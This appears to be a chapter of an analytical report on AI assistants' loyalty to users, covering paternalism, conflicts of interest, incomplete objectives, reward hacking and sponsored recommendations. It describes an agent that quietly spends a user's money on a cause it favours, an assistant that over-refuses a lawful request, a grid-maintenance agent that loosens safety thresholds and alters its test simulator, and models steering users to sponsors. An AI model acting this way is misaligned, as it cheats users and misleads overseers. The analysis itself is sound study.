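If neither a user's requests nor their behaviour establishes what is good for them, someone else has to judge, usually the AI system's provider. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that conversational assistants should meet a fiduciary standard and accepts that they would then refuse some requests, such as those for advice on self-harm. Few people would want a doctor to help a patient harm himself, or a lawyer to explain how to commit a crime, even though refusing would frustrate the patient or client.

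An assistant devoted to its user's welfare may refuse too much. Erickson considers a user who asks for the best vape. If the assistant turned her away for the sake of her health, it would insult an adult who has made a lawful choice. Erickson argues that a fiduciary should act as an adviser, not a moral authority, so the assistant can give the information with a warning and refuse only in egregious cases. The relevant considerations include whether the harm is acute or chronic, how severe and likely it is, and whether it falls on other people. These favour answering the question about vaping, where the harm builds up slowly and falls mainly on the user. Erickson acknowledges that they do not provide a rule for cases between this one and the egregious ones.

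Riedl and Desai worry about a provider that acts on its own values. In their example, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for less than $500. Two sellers offer identical phonographs, and the agent buys the more expensive one because its seller has pledged to help end animal cruelty, which matches the values the model learned in training. The agent has kept to the budget, and nobody has paid a commission. Riedl and Desai still consider the purchase disloyal because the developer's idea of harmlessness has cost the user money. They conclude that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where that would break the law.

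These positions are easier to reconcile than they appear. Erickson's assistant refuses for the user's sake and can do so openly, which leaves the user free to look elsewhere. The phonograph agent spends its user's money on someone else's cause without telling her. If it had shown her both prices and mentioned the pledge, she could have decided whether the cause was worth the difference in price.

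Riedl and Desai disagree with Erickson about lawful acts that hurt other people. Riedl and Desai describe bots that book restaurant tables in order to resell the reservations, which can leave the restaurant with empty tables. If a user asked for this where it is legal, loyalty under their rule would favour making the bookings, although they also want agents to disclose whom they represent so that the restaurant can refuse. Erickson would let an assistant decline highly unethical acts as well as illegal ones. The legal boundary is clearer and harder for a provider to stretch in its own favour, but a good deal of harmful conduct is either not covered by law or covered ambiguously. On either view, loyalty does not extend to illegal acts. The duty in section 8.09 to follow instructions covers only lawful ones, so an agent has no duty to help its user defraud a seller, however much the user would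 save.

A conflict of interest makes paternalism more dangerous. A provider that can decide what is in its customers' best interests could use that discretion to justify selling the 380-euro ticket, and might even believe its own argument. There is a good case for using the traveller's informed preference as the ordinary standard and asking her when it is unclear. The provider would then override her wishes only to prevent severe harm to her that would be hard to reverse.

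### Several beneficiaries

The systems discussed so far serve one person, but Benthall and Shekman's procedure for designing or auditing a fiduciary AI system also covers systems with several principals, the people whose interests the system must serve. The designer starts with the context in which the system will work, including its purpose and the roles and norms that apply there, then identifies the principals and asks whether some have priority. Technical considerations alone cannot settle this. A medical system might have patients as its principals, while the staff who operate it are only users. It could then follow the staff's instructions strictly but exercise judgement on the patients' behalf. For a system that books company travel, both the employer who pays and the employee who flies are plausible principals.

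Next, the designer assesses each principal's interests, but only in the role that matters. The travel desk has to know how the employee feels about long layovers, and it can leave the rest of her life alone. Benthall and Shekman discuss three kinds of evidence:

- **Behaviour.** A technique called inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's actions to the goals that would explain them. Many different goals can explain the same actions, and if the person acts irrationally, her actions cannot identify the right one.
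- **Stated preferences.** People can say what they value, but their answers change with the wording of the question and are sometimes inconsistent.
- **Measures of well-being.** Surveys can ask directly how people are doing, but the answers reflect much that has nothing to do with the assistant.

Benthall and Shekman therefore suggest combining the sources, along with any standard that the law supplies, such as the prudent investor rule.

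The designer then has to combine the interests into one objective before checking the whole system for loyalty and care. Trustees and company directors face the same problem, and the law gives them a duty of impartiality, which does not require them to treat everyone equally. Directors may make a decision that favours one class of shareholders over another, as long as neither self-interest nor favouritism influences how they balance the interests. They should look to the purpose of the relationship for guidance.

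Suppose the travel desk's assistant scores three flights from 0 to 10 for the employer, who cares mostly about cost, and for the employee, who cares mostly about time. For each flight, it multiplies each party's score by that party's weight and adds the two results. The last three columns show the totals for different weights, with the employer's weight first.

| Flight | Employer's score | Employee's score | 70:30 | 50:50 | 30:70 |
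|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, two stops | 10 | 1 | **7.3** | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mid-priced, one stop | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | **6.0** | 6.0 |
| Expensive, direct | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 5.5 | **6.9** |

Each set of weights selects a different flight. Better data about the two people would not determine which one to choose, because no flight is best for both. Benthall and Shekman cite Baum's argument that rules for aggregation are necessarily moral choices by the designer. This is true even of equal weights, because using them assumes that a point on the employee's scale matters as much as a point on the employer's.

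The duty of impartiality concerns the reasons for choosing the weights. An employer might choose weights of 30:70 because its staff have to work on arrival, and booking the direct flight would then be fair. The provider would breach the duty if it chose the same weights because the direct airline pays it a commission, even though it would book the same seat.

People can also exploit a system that relies on what they tell it. If the employee knows that the weights are equal, she can report scores of 0, 4 and 10 instead of her true 1, 6 and 9. The totals become 5, 5 and 6, and she gets the direct flight. Benthall and Shekman cite the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that a voting rule that picks one winner from rankings must let a single voter decide, restrict the outcome to two options, or be open to insincere votes. The theorem does not cover numerical scores, but the example shows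 that they have a similar weakness. Benthall and Shekman recommend assessing people's interests separately from combining them. This makes manipulation harder because the system does not continually relearn those interests from people's latest choices.

### One provider on both sides of a sale

A compromise between an employer and an employee may suit both reasonably well, but a buyer and a seller haggling over a price have directly opposed interests. Suppose someone will sell a used piano for 800 euros or more, and a buyer will pay up to 1,000. Each uses an AI agent from the same provider, which charges 3% of the price. Both would accept any price in that range, but every extra euro for the seller comes from the buyer. The provider earns 24 euros if the piano sells for 800 and 30 if it sells for 1,000, so it gains when the buyer pays more.

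The provider has a conflict of duties because it serves both sides, and it would have this conflict even if it charged no fee. The percentage fee adds a conflict of interest, which favours the seller.

Section 8.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement forbids an agent to be, or to represent, the opposing party in business it is handling for its principal. Section 8.06 allows this if the principal consents. An agent that acts for both sides must deal with each fairly and in good faith, and must tell each that it also acts for the other. It must also disclose to each principal any other facts that it knows or should know would reasonably affect her judgement, unless she already knows them or does not wish to know them. According to the law firm Stimmel Law's website, such dual agency is likewise permissible only with the informed and voluntary consent of both buyer and seller.

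If these rules bind the provider in the piano sale, the facts to disclose would presumably include the 3% fee. The seller would certainly also bargain differently if he knew that the buyer's limit was 1,000 euros, but section 8.05 forbids an agent to pass on a principal's confidential information for someone else's purposes. The duty to disclose therefore conflicts with the duty of confidentiality unless buyer and seller agree beforehand which facts the agent will not disclose. A provider might reply that it runs a separate AI agent for each side and that neither can see the other's instructions. That would protect the buyer's limit, but the same company would still control both agents and collect the larger fee.

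Anthropic's market for employees' belongings is the closest experiment to this situation, because one company's models represented both sides and struck deals without asking anyone for approval. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the mixed markets, the choice of model could matter a great deal, as when an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65 and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of the sellers who gave that instruction. Anthropic reran the book market dozens of times and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), a study of bargaining between consumers' and sellers' agents,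 also found that users with less capable agents lose significant sums to stronger agents.

A provider with agents on both sides could therefore favour the seller without telling its agents to do so, by giving the seller a stronger model, perhaps as part of a more expensive subscription. The fairness ratings suggest that many buyers would not notice. Anthropic's evidence comes from small groups of its own employees trading low-value goods, and the company was testing its own products. It also took no percentage of the price in either market, so the experiments do not show how far a 3% fee would push the piano's price towards 1,000 euros.

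## How optimising an incomplete measure harms the beneficiary

Any measure a booking site's engineers choose for their assistant, such as completed bookings or customer ratings, will leave out part of what travellers care about. Even a small omission can do considerable damage, and making the assistant more capable may not reduce it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out some of the conditions under which these problems arise.

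### A model of incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who can change the world only through a robot, the paper's word for any AI agent. It describes each state of the world by L numbers, one for each attribute the designer cares about. For a designer serving a traveller, the attributes might include the money the traveller keeps, the traveller's comfort and the airline's reliability. Higher numbers are better, so welfare, U, rises with every attribute.

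Resources are limited. A function C represents how much of them a state uses, and a state is feasible only if C is at most zero. C rises with every attribute, so any improvement uses resources. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The designer gives the robot a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then moves through feasible states towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

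Theorem 1 applies to any continuous proxy that rises with each of its J attributes. If the process settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its minimum there. Suppose instead that comfort is missing from the proxy but is still above its minimum in the final state. The robot could reduce comfort slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state would be feasible and score higher, so the earlier state could not have been final.

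Suppose a booking assistant is scored on the price of the tickets it sells, and the Lisbon traveller has said she will pay up to 400 euros. The score omits the money left in her budget. If flights were available at every price, only her limit would cap the price the assistant recommends. It would pass over the 200-euro and 380-euro tickets for one at 400 euros, leaving her with nothing from the budget.

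Theorem 1 alone does not establish that the final state is bad. The minimum may be tolerable, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, and the process may never settle. Theorem 2 addresses how bad things can get. It requires that, for every level of welfare u, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

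If this condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, a robot that keeps improving its proxy score will eventually bring welfare down to u or below, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is no such guarantee. The argument resembles the first proof. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among those at least as good as u. From that state, the robot can take a little from a missing attribute to raise an attribute in the proxy. The new score is higher than that of any state at least as good as u, so the new state must be worse than u.

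The condition can fail when trade-offs never get worse. Suppose welfare is the sum of two attributes, and that sum cannot exceed zero. A robot could move resources from the second attribute to the first forever, one for one, and welfare would stay at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the welfare gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute its "sensitivity". They prove that, under some further technical assumptions, the condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Many things people value work roughly this way. For example, cutting the first hour from a long journey is usually worth more than cutting the fifth.

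### Two worked examples

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, content diversity and community well-being. Welfare is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

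Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares of these values add up to 100, which is the limit. The system then raises revenue and engagement together, and lowers diversity and well-being equally to stay within the limit.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
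| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, welfare rises with the score, so an engineer who stopped checking when welfare reached 20 would have good evidence that raising the score helps. But by the time revenue and engagement reach 7, the score is seven times its starting value and welfare has fallen back to 16. The last step adds only 0.14 to the score and lowers welfare by 1.86.

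In this example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its value. At the start, a unit of resource adds about 0.5 to welfare if spent on revenue, but only 0.07 if spent on diversity. The turning point comes when every attribute is at 5, where the sensitivities are equal. After that, the system moves resources to where they add less to welfare.

The loss stops at 14.1 because the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. The square of a negative number is positive, so negative diversity would use up resources instead of freeing them. Strictly speaking, the example breaks the model's assumption that C rises with every attribute over its whole range.

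A smaller example satisfies that assumption, and welfare in it has no lower bound. Let welfare be x + y, subject to exp(x) + exp(y) ≤ 2, where exp is the exponential function. Both attributes start at 0, the best feasible state, with welfare of 0. The proxy contains only x. When the system raises x to 0.5, y has to fall to about −1.05, and welfare drops to about −0.5. At x = 0.69, y is about −5.07 and welfare about −4.4. Raising x by a further 0.003 lowers welfare to about −7.4. x can never reach ln 2 (about 0.6931), but as it gets closer, y and welfare fall without limit.

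Real losses usually have a limit, such as the money and the holiday a traveller can lose to a bad booking. The theorems also assume that the system eventually reaches the highest possible score, or gets arbitrarily close to it, and they do not show how long this takes. They are better evidence that a fixed proxy can turn harmful than of how much harm a particular product will do.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

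Economists had reached related conclusions about human workers decades earlier. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which standardised tests barely measure. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

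In earlier economic models, the agent had only one task, and a bonus encouraged him to put more effort into it. With several tasks, a bonus also affects how he divides his attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus when the principal can measure one task but not the other. If the measurement is exact, and the agent does some of both tasks, their formula reduces to:

Best bonus per unit of measured effort = B₁ − d × B₂

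Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of an extra unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and d is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. Suppose B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks do not interfere, d is 0 and the best bonus is 1. If an extra hour on test preparation displaces half an hour of other teaching, the best bonus falls to 0.5, and if it displaces a full hour, the best bonus falls to 0. But if teaching the basics also makes it easier to teach creative thinking, d is negative. If d is −0.5, the best bonus is 1.5, because rewarding the measured task also encourages the unmeasured one.

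Suppose a client hires a builder to renovate her house. She can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the work is worthless to her if he neglects these entirely. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides it. If she offered a bonus for punctuality, he would put all his effort into finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that she should pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

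There is some evidence that companies weaken incentives in this way. Fast-food franchisees typically keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants usually receive no explicit bonus for sales or profits. A franchisee has a reason to look after the restaurant because they benefit from its long-term value, whereas a salaried manager with a large sales bonus might let it run down. This pattern fits the theory, though companies may have other reasons for it.

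*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. The effect of distortion is easiest to see without risk. Suppose a company's developers divide their effort on a booking assistant between making the checkout smoother and improving fare comparisons. Each unit of effort is worth 5 to the company if spent on the checkout and 8.66 if spent on fare comparisons. The company measures performance by completed bookings, which rise by 10 for each unit spent on the checkout and are unaffected by work on fare comparisons.

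These numbers form two arrows, (5, 8.66) for value and (10, 0) for the measure. Both have length 10, and the 60-degree angle between them represents the distortion. At 0 degrees, the measure would reward each kind of effort in proportion to its value.

Suppose the cost of effort is half the sum of the squares of the units put into the checkout and into fare comparisons. In the ideal case, the team puts 5 units into the checkout and 8.66 into fare comparisons, which creates value of 100 at a cost of 50, for a surplus of 50. But a team that cares only about its bonus ignores fare comparisons. If it receives the full bonus of 1 for each point of the measure, it puts 10 units into the checkout, which creates value of 50 at a cost of 50, for a surplus of zero. At half that rate, it puts in 5 units, which creates value of 25 at a cost of 12.5. The surplus of 12.5 is the largest that any bonus based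 on this measure can produce.

In general, the best attainable surplus is the ideal surplus multiplied by the squared cosine of the angle between the two arrows. In the following table, both arrows have length 10 and the angle varies.

| Angle between measure and value | Best bonus rate | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 37.5 | 36.6 |
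| 60° | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 75° | 0.26 | 3.3 | −24.1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | −50 |

At any angle below 90 degrees, doubling the best rate wipes out the surplus, and a higher rate produces a loss. A measure that is useful at a low rate can therefore be worse than no measure when the company sets a high rate.

The loss at 75 degrees is wasted effort, because the team still creates value of 25.9 but at a cost of 50. Beyond 90 degrees, raising the measure directly destroys value. When two flights are otherwise equivalent, every euro added to the ticket price leaves the traveller a euro worse off, so a score that rewards higher prices points in exactly the opposite direction from her welfare, and no positive bonus for that score would help her.

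### Results about AI agents

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply this kind of economics to AI systems. Reward hacking means exploiting gaps in an evaluation to get a high score without doing what the principal wanted. Wang and Huang argue that it is a predictable result of optimising any agent under an evaluation that covers only part of what matters, although developers often treat it as a series of bugs to fix one at a time.

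Their main result assumes that the quality of the work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the agent's behaviour responds to the evaluation, and that the agent has limited resources, such as computation. It also assumes that extra effort on any dimension brings diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the dimensions. The weight on an evaluated dimension is λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is the evaluator's reward, w is the principal's true valuation and λ is the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent. The weight on an unevaluated dimension is only (1 − λ)w. The agent therefore puts no more effort into unevaluated dimensions than the principal would want, and usually less, so the overall result falls short of the ideal.

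Suppose that an answer's accuracy and clarity are equally valuable, but the evaluation covers only clarity. The agent has 100 units of computation, and each quality equals the square root of the units spent on it. Spending 50 units on each gives the highest total quality, about 14.1. If λ is 0.5 and both r and w are 1, the agent gives clarity a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.5. It then spends 80 units on clarity and 20 on accuracy, which reduces total quality to about 13.4.

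Accuracy falls sharply, but total quality is only about 5% below the ideal. An agent with perfectly balanced priorities and half the computation would achieve a total of 10. The result therefore shows that an incompletely evaluated agent does worse than a perfect one, but not that the principal would be better off without it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach the stronger conclusion that welfare can fall below its starting level, because they assume that the agent optimises only its proxy. In Wang and Huang's model, the agent still gives some weight to the principal's goals.

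Wang and Huang also propose a way to predict distortion before a product is released. Developers often have direct access to the program that scores a model's answers, so they can calculate how strongly it rewards each quality. Dividing the agent's weight for a quality by the principal's gives what they call a distortion index. They claim that an evaluated quality with an index below 1 will receive too little effort, but this does not follow. If the reward for clarity in the example were halved, its index would be 0.75, yet the agent would still spend about 69 units on it, well above the ideal 50. The agent's effort on clarity depends on how its index compares with the index for accuracy, which is 0.5.

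An AI agent may use several tools, such as a flight search, a calendar and a payment system. Errors can occur in any one tool or between any two, for instance when the agent copies the wrong date from the calendar into the search. If each tool and each pair needs its own check, five tools require 15 checks and 20 tools require 210. A company that can afford three checks per tool would cover all of them with five tools but only 29% with 20. Wang and Huang prove that the share covered approaches zero as the number of tools grows, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of that number.

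They then infer that distortion must grow as coverage shrinks, but their earlier result does not prove this, and distortion can shrink too. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable qualities, the evaluation covers one of them, and the rest of the example stays the same. Coverage has fallen from 50% to 1%, but the shortfall from the ideal drops from about 5% to about 0.5%, because the one overvalued quality now takes up only about 4% of the agent's effort. The shortfall could be larger if the evaluator rewarded that quality much more. Having more tools makes an agent harder to check, but the damage also depends on how much the evaluation shifts effort towards the aspects it covers.

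An evaluator could give the whole trip a single score instead of checking each part. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But one number is enough if it reflects everything that matters in the right proportions, as U does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The difficulty is building an evaluator that produces such a number. Wang and Huang report no experiments, though they suggest giving the same model different numbers of tools and measuring the qualities the evaluation leaves out. They also conjecture that sufficiently capable agents would start to undermine the evaluation itself, but acknowledge that they have not proved this.

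In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider much more capable systems. They ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make an objective safe when it rewards outcomes regardless of how the system achieves them. They compare a robot that acts without any information about the world or its designer's wishes, which will probably fall over and lie there, with a highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal, which might rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold that lies between the performance levels of these two robots.

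Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent could loosen the thresholds to prevent shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Its score would improve, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout would increase. A less competent agent could not do this. The designer could rule out this trick once she knew about it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

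Their first theorem sets a minimum on how many bits of information about the designer's preferences a safe proxy must contain. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal get worse relative to the safety threshold. The second is 1 divided by the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. If that chance is small, the designer has to describe many good outcomes, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable.

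The minimum depends heavily on the numbers assumed. On a scale where the best possible outcome scores 1, suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary goal yields about 0.01 (including an allowance for variation), and the chance of attaining any given outcome is one in a million. The theorem then requires about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues, however, suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on these figures, which are illustrations rather than measurements.

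The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Human preferences are more regular. For example, someone who hates a 14-hour layover will probably hate a 15-hour one too. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalisation to future work.

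### When a crude measure works well

Companies routinely use crude measures, often to their customers' benefit. Suppose a new booking site judges its assistant by the share of visitors who book. The assistant often confuses dates and shows fares that are no longer available. Fixing these errors would raise that share and serve travellers better, even though the measure includes neither accuracy nor price.

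Sometimes the measured and unmeasured attributes rise together. This corresponds to a negative d in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula and to a small angle in Baker's model, where a measure at 30 degrees can still achieve three-quarters of the ideal surplus. Wang and Huang accept that effort spent on some qualities can benefit related ones that are neglected, but they expect some distortion to remain unless the two are perfectly correlated.

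A crude measure also does less damage, and can even leave people better off, when there are unused resources. Suppose the recommender system had started with all four attributes at 1. The squares would add up to only 4 out of a possible 100. The system could raise revenue and engagement to 7 each without reducing diversity or well-being, and welfare would rise from 4 to 16. Only then would further gains in revenue and engagement have to come from the unmeasured attributes. Even if the system continued until both of those reached zero, welfare would be 14.1, still well above the initial 4.

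The strength of the optimisation matters too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a proxy is reliable for small changes if it contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity at the time and the system does not waste resources. The guarantee does not cover a wasteful system, which could ruin an unmeasured attribute for a negligible gain in its score. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity until they reach 5, where the proxy stops helping. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore recommend updating the proxy as conditions change.

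Marklund and colleagues prove a similar result that they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information a designer can communicate, some proxy improves on the uninformed starting point, as long as she limits the optimisation to the right degree and some of the available starting behaviours are better than others. Developers already limit optimisation in a similar way when they penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour during training, or stop training early. The theorem guarantees that a suitable limit exists but does not specify what it is.

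A more capable model can optimise a flawed measure harder, but it may also be better at recognising what a traveller wants and has not said, which would reduce λ in Wang and Huang's model. The danger is greatest when a developer uses the extra capability mainly to raise the score. Once the booking site has fixed its wrong dates and outdated fares, its engineers will have fewer ways to increase bookings while also helping customers. If they keep trying to increase bookings, they may turn to creating false urgency or hiding a flight's drawbacks.

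### Harm without disloyalty

None of these results requires anyone to profit from the beneficiary's loss. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the designer herself is worse off when optimising the proxy causes harm. The models show how an incomplete measure causes harm, but not that whoever chose it was disloyal or even had a conflict of interest.

The recommender example shows the two problems separately. The table gives the designer's welfare, which includes advertising revenue that goes to her company and does nothing for users. If users care only about engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, their best feasible state has no advertising revenue and about 5.8 of each of those three attributes, for a total of 17.3. The company's best state has all four attributes at 5, which gives users 15. Fully optimising the proxy leaves users with 7.1.

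Users therefore end up 10.2 below their best possible result. They lose 2.3 because the company wants revenue, which users do not care about, and the other 7.9 because the company's proxy leaves out things the company itself values. A complete measure of the company's goals would recover only the 7.9. The company also has a reason to adopt such a measure, since its own welfare is 14.1 and could be 20.

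The two interests also diverge during the optimisation. From the original starting point, users do best when revenue and engagement reach about 3.2 each, where the users' total is 15.8. The company does best when each reaches 5. Between these two points, every further increase benefits the company at its users' expense, so a company following even a perfect measure of its own welfare would not stop before 5. A company that had undertaken to put its users first would have to stop at 3.2.

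## Conflicts built in by the provider's commercial interests

Companies built commercial preferences into automated advice before they had language models. US airlines did so in the booking systems that travel agents used in the early 1980s. According to the US financial regulator, the broker Charles Schwab did so in an automated investment service between 2015 and 2018. In both cases, officials recorded how the preference worked and who gained from it.

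### Reservation screens that put their owners first

In the early 1980s, US travel agents usually looked up and booked flights on computerised reservation systems, most of which airlines owned. GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that United's Apollo and American Airlines' Sabre together handled about 70% of the domestic revenue that travel agents booked. Other airlines had to appear in these systems because they depended on travel agents for most of their sales.

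Until late 1984, a reservation system could list its owner airline's flights first. Travel agents then booked more passengers on those flights and fewer on other airlines' flights, even if everything on the screen was accurate. If a search found 20 flights and the screen held six at a time, an owner with six mediocre flights could fill the first screen with them. The travel agent would find a better flight only by continuing to look, so a customer with an honest agent could still end up on a worse flight.

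The advantage was valuable, though its size is uncertain. A 1983 analysis for United estimated that installing Apollo in a travel agency, instead of another airline's system, would raise United's revenue by 13%. United later argued that roughly half of this was revenue it had avoided losing to the rival that would otherwise have supplied the system. GAO concluded that the evidence was insufficient to establish a figure.

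The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated the industry, adopted rules in 1984 that required unbiased displays. Owners also had to share, at a reasonable price, the data their systems generated, and they could not discriminate between other airlines when setting booking fees. United challenged the rules in court and lost in 1985, according to the Federal Register (2004), the US government's official journal.

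The rules reduced the extra revenue that owners earned from their systems, but the dispute continued. United and American set uniform booking fees, which were much higher than some airlines had paid before. Other airlines alleged that the screens were still biased and that airlines without their own systems still lacked equal access to marketing data. GAO did not examine how well the government was enforcing the rules, so its report does not establish whether these allegations were true.

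GAO (1992) later asked Congress to end the remaining differences in how the systems treated their owners and other airlines. The Department of Transportation's *Fair Displays of Airline Services in Computer Reservations Systems (CRSs)* (1997) then added two rules to help travel agents obtain a fair and complete display. The department phased out the CRS rules in 2004, after twenty years, but kept its authority to act against anticompetitive conduct. Regulators thus spent years dealing with other forms of favouritism after banning the most obvious one, though this history does not show how much bias survived after 1984.

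### Cash in Schwab's automated portfolios

A robo-adviser is software that chooses and manages a client's investments. Schwab advertised its version as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. In June 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, charged three Schwab subsidiaries with misleading their clients.

Schwab's robo-adviser kept part of each client's money in cash. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. But the company's own data showed that, in most market conditions, the cash would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Schwab moved the cash to an affiliated bank, which lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned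 and the interest it paid to clients.

Suppose a client has $100,000 and the software holds $10,000 of it in cash. The bank pays her 0.5% on the cash and lends it out at 3%, so it keeps $250 a year. If she could have earned 6% by investing the $10,000, she gives up $550 a year. The client loses more than the company gains, as with the two Lisbon flights.

According to the SEC, the company's interest affected how much of the client's money was kept in cash. The head of the SEC's enforcement division said that amount depended on "how much money the company wanted to make". The software might have invested the other $90,000 perfectly, and a client who examined its choice of shares and bonds would not have found the conflict there.

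The subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. About $52 million of this was disgorgement (profits that a company has to give up) and interest, and $135 million was a civil penalty. Disgorgement is based on the company's gain, and the SEC did not estimate the clients' total loss in its announcement. The subsidiaries also had to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing.

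In a statement quoted in Retirement Income Journal's *Robo-advice settlement costs Schwab $185 million* (2022), Schwab defended the product as a way for investors to avoid an advisory fee by letting the company hold some of their money in cash. This can be a fair bargain, since a client with a small account might well prefer losing some of her return to paying a fee. But she has to know the cost to compare the two, and the SEC alleged that Schwab had concealed it. In its own statement on the settlement, Schwab told clients that holding cash can affect a portfolio's performance, for example when riskier assets do better.

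### Four ways to profit from a customer's choices

In the Lisbon example, the conflict comes from a commission. A third party can also sponsor a provider by paying a fixed fee for prominence. Unlike a percentage commission, this fee does not depend on which ticket a traveller buys. But a sponsor that receives too few bookings may not renew the contract, so the provider still has a reason to favour that sponsor.

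Self-preferencing means favouring one's own products, as United could do on Apollo. Schwab's cash allocation was similar because the money went to an affiliated bank. No outside company pays for this preference, so a rule covering only third-party payments would not apply. The financial incentive can also be stronger. If the more expensive airline owned the booking site, it would keep its whole profit on the 380-euro ticket instead of paying a 38-euro commission.

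A provider can also profit when people use its assistant for longer or keep coming back. Suppose an assistant can plan a weekend trip in four messages, or in eight if it asks its questions one at a time. Each message costs the provider 1 cent to answer and brings in 3 cents from advertising. The provider makes 8 cents from the short conversation and 16 cents from the long one. If the user paid a flat subscription instead, the long conversation would cost the provider 4 cents more than the short one. The provider would still have some reason to encourage use, since frequent users are probably more likely to renew.

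The remaining form of conflict concerns how a provider uses information that a client hands over to get a service. Airlines without a reservation system complained that the owners of these systems used the data in them to compete unfairly, which helps explain why the 1984 rules covered data as well as displays. A personal assistant may collect much more information. If a traveller sets a limit of 400 euros, a provider that earns commission could steer them towards options that cost close to that amount.

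These interests can easily occur together. A booking site might sell its own package holidays, take commission on flights, and show advertisements chosen using past conversations. Removing one of these sources of income would leave the others in place.

### How language models treat a sponsor

Wu and colleagues based their experiments on seven situations in which the company's interest and the user's can diverge. Their framework draws on US law against deceptive advertising and on the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that people in a cooperative conversation expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear.

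| Situation | What would serve the user | What would serve the company |
|---|---|---|
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommending the cheaper product | Recommending the sponsored product |
| The user asks to buy from a company that is not a sponsor | Completing the purchase | Suggesting the sponsor instead |
| The user wants information about both products | Describing both honestly | Flattering the sponsored product or lying about it |
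| The user might be wary of a sponsored recommendation | Disclosing the sponsorship | Leaving it out |
| The sponsored product has a flaw | Mentioning the flaw | Hiding it |
| The model can do a task that a sponsor also offers to do | Doing the task | Sending the user to the sponsor |
| A sponsor's service would probably harm the user | Leaving it out | Recommending it |

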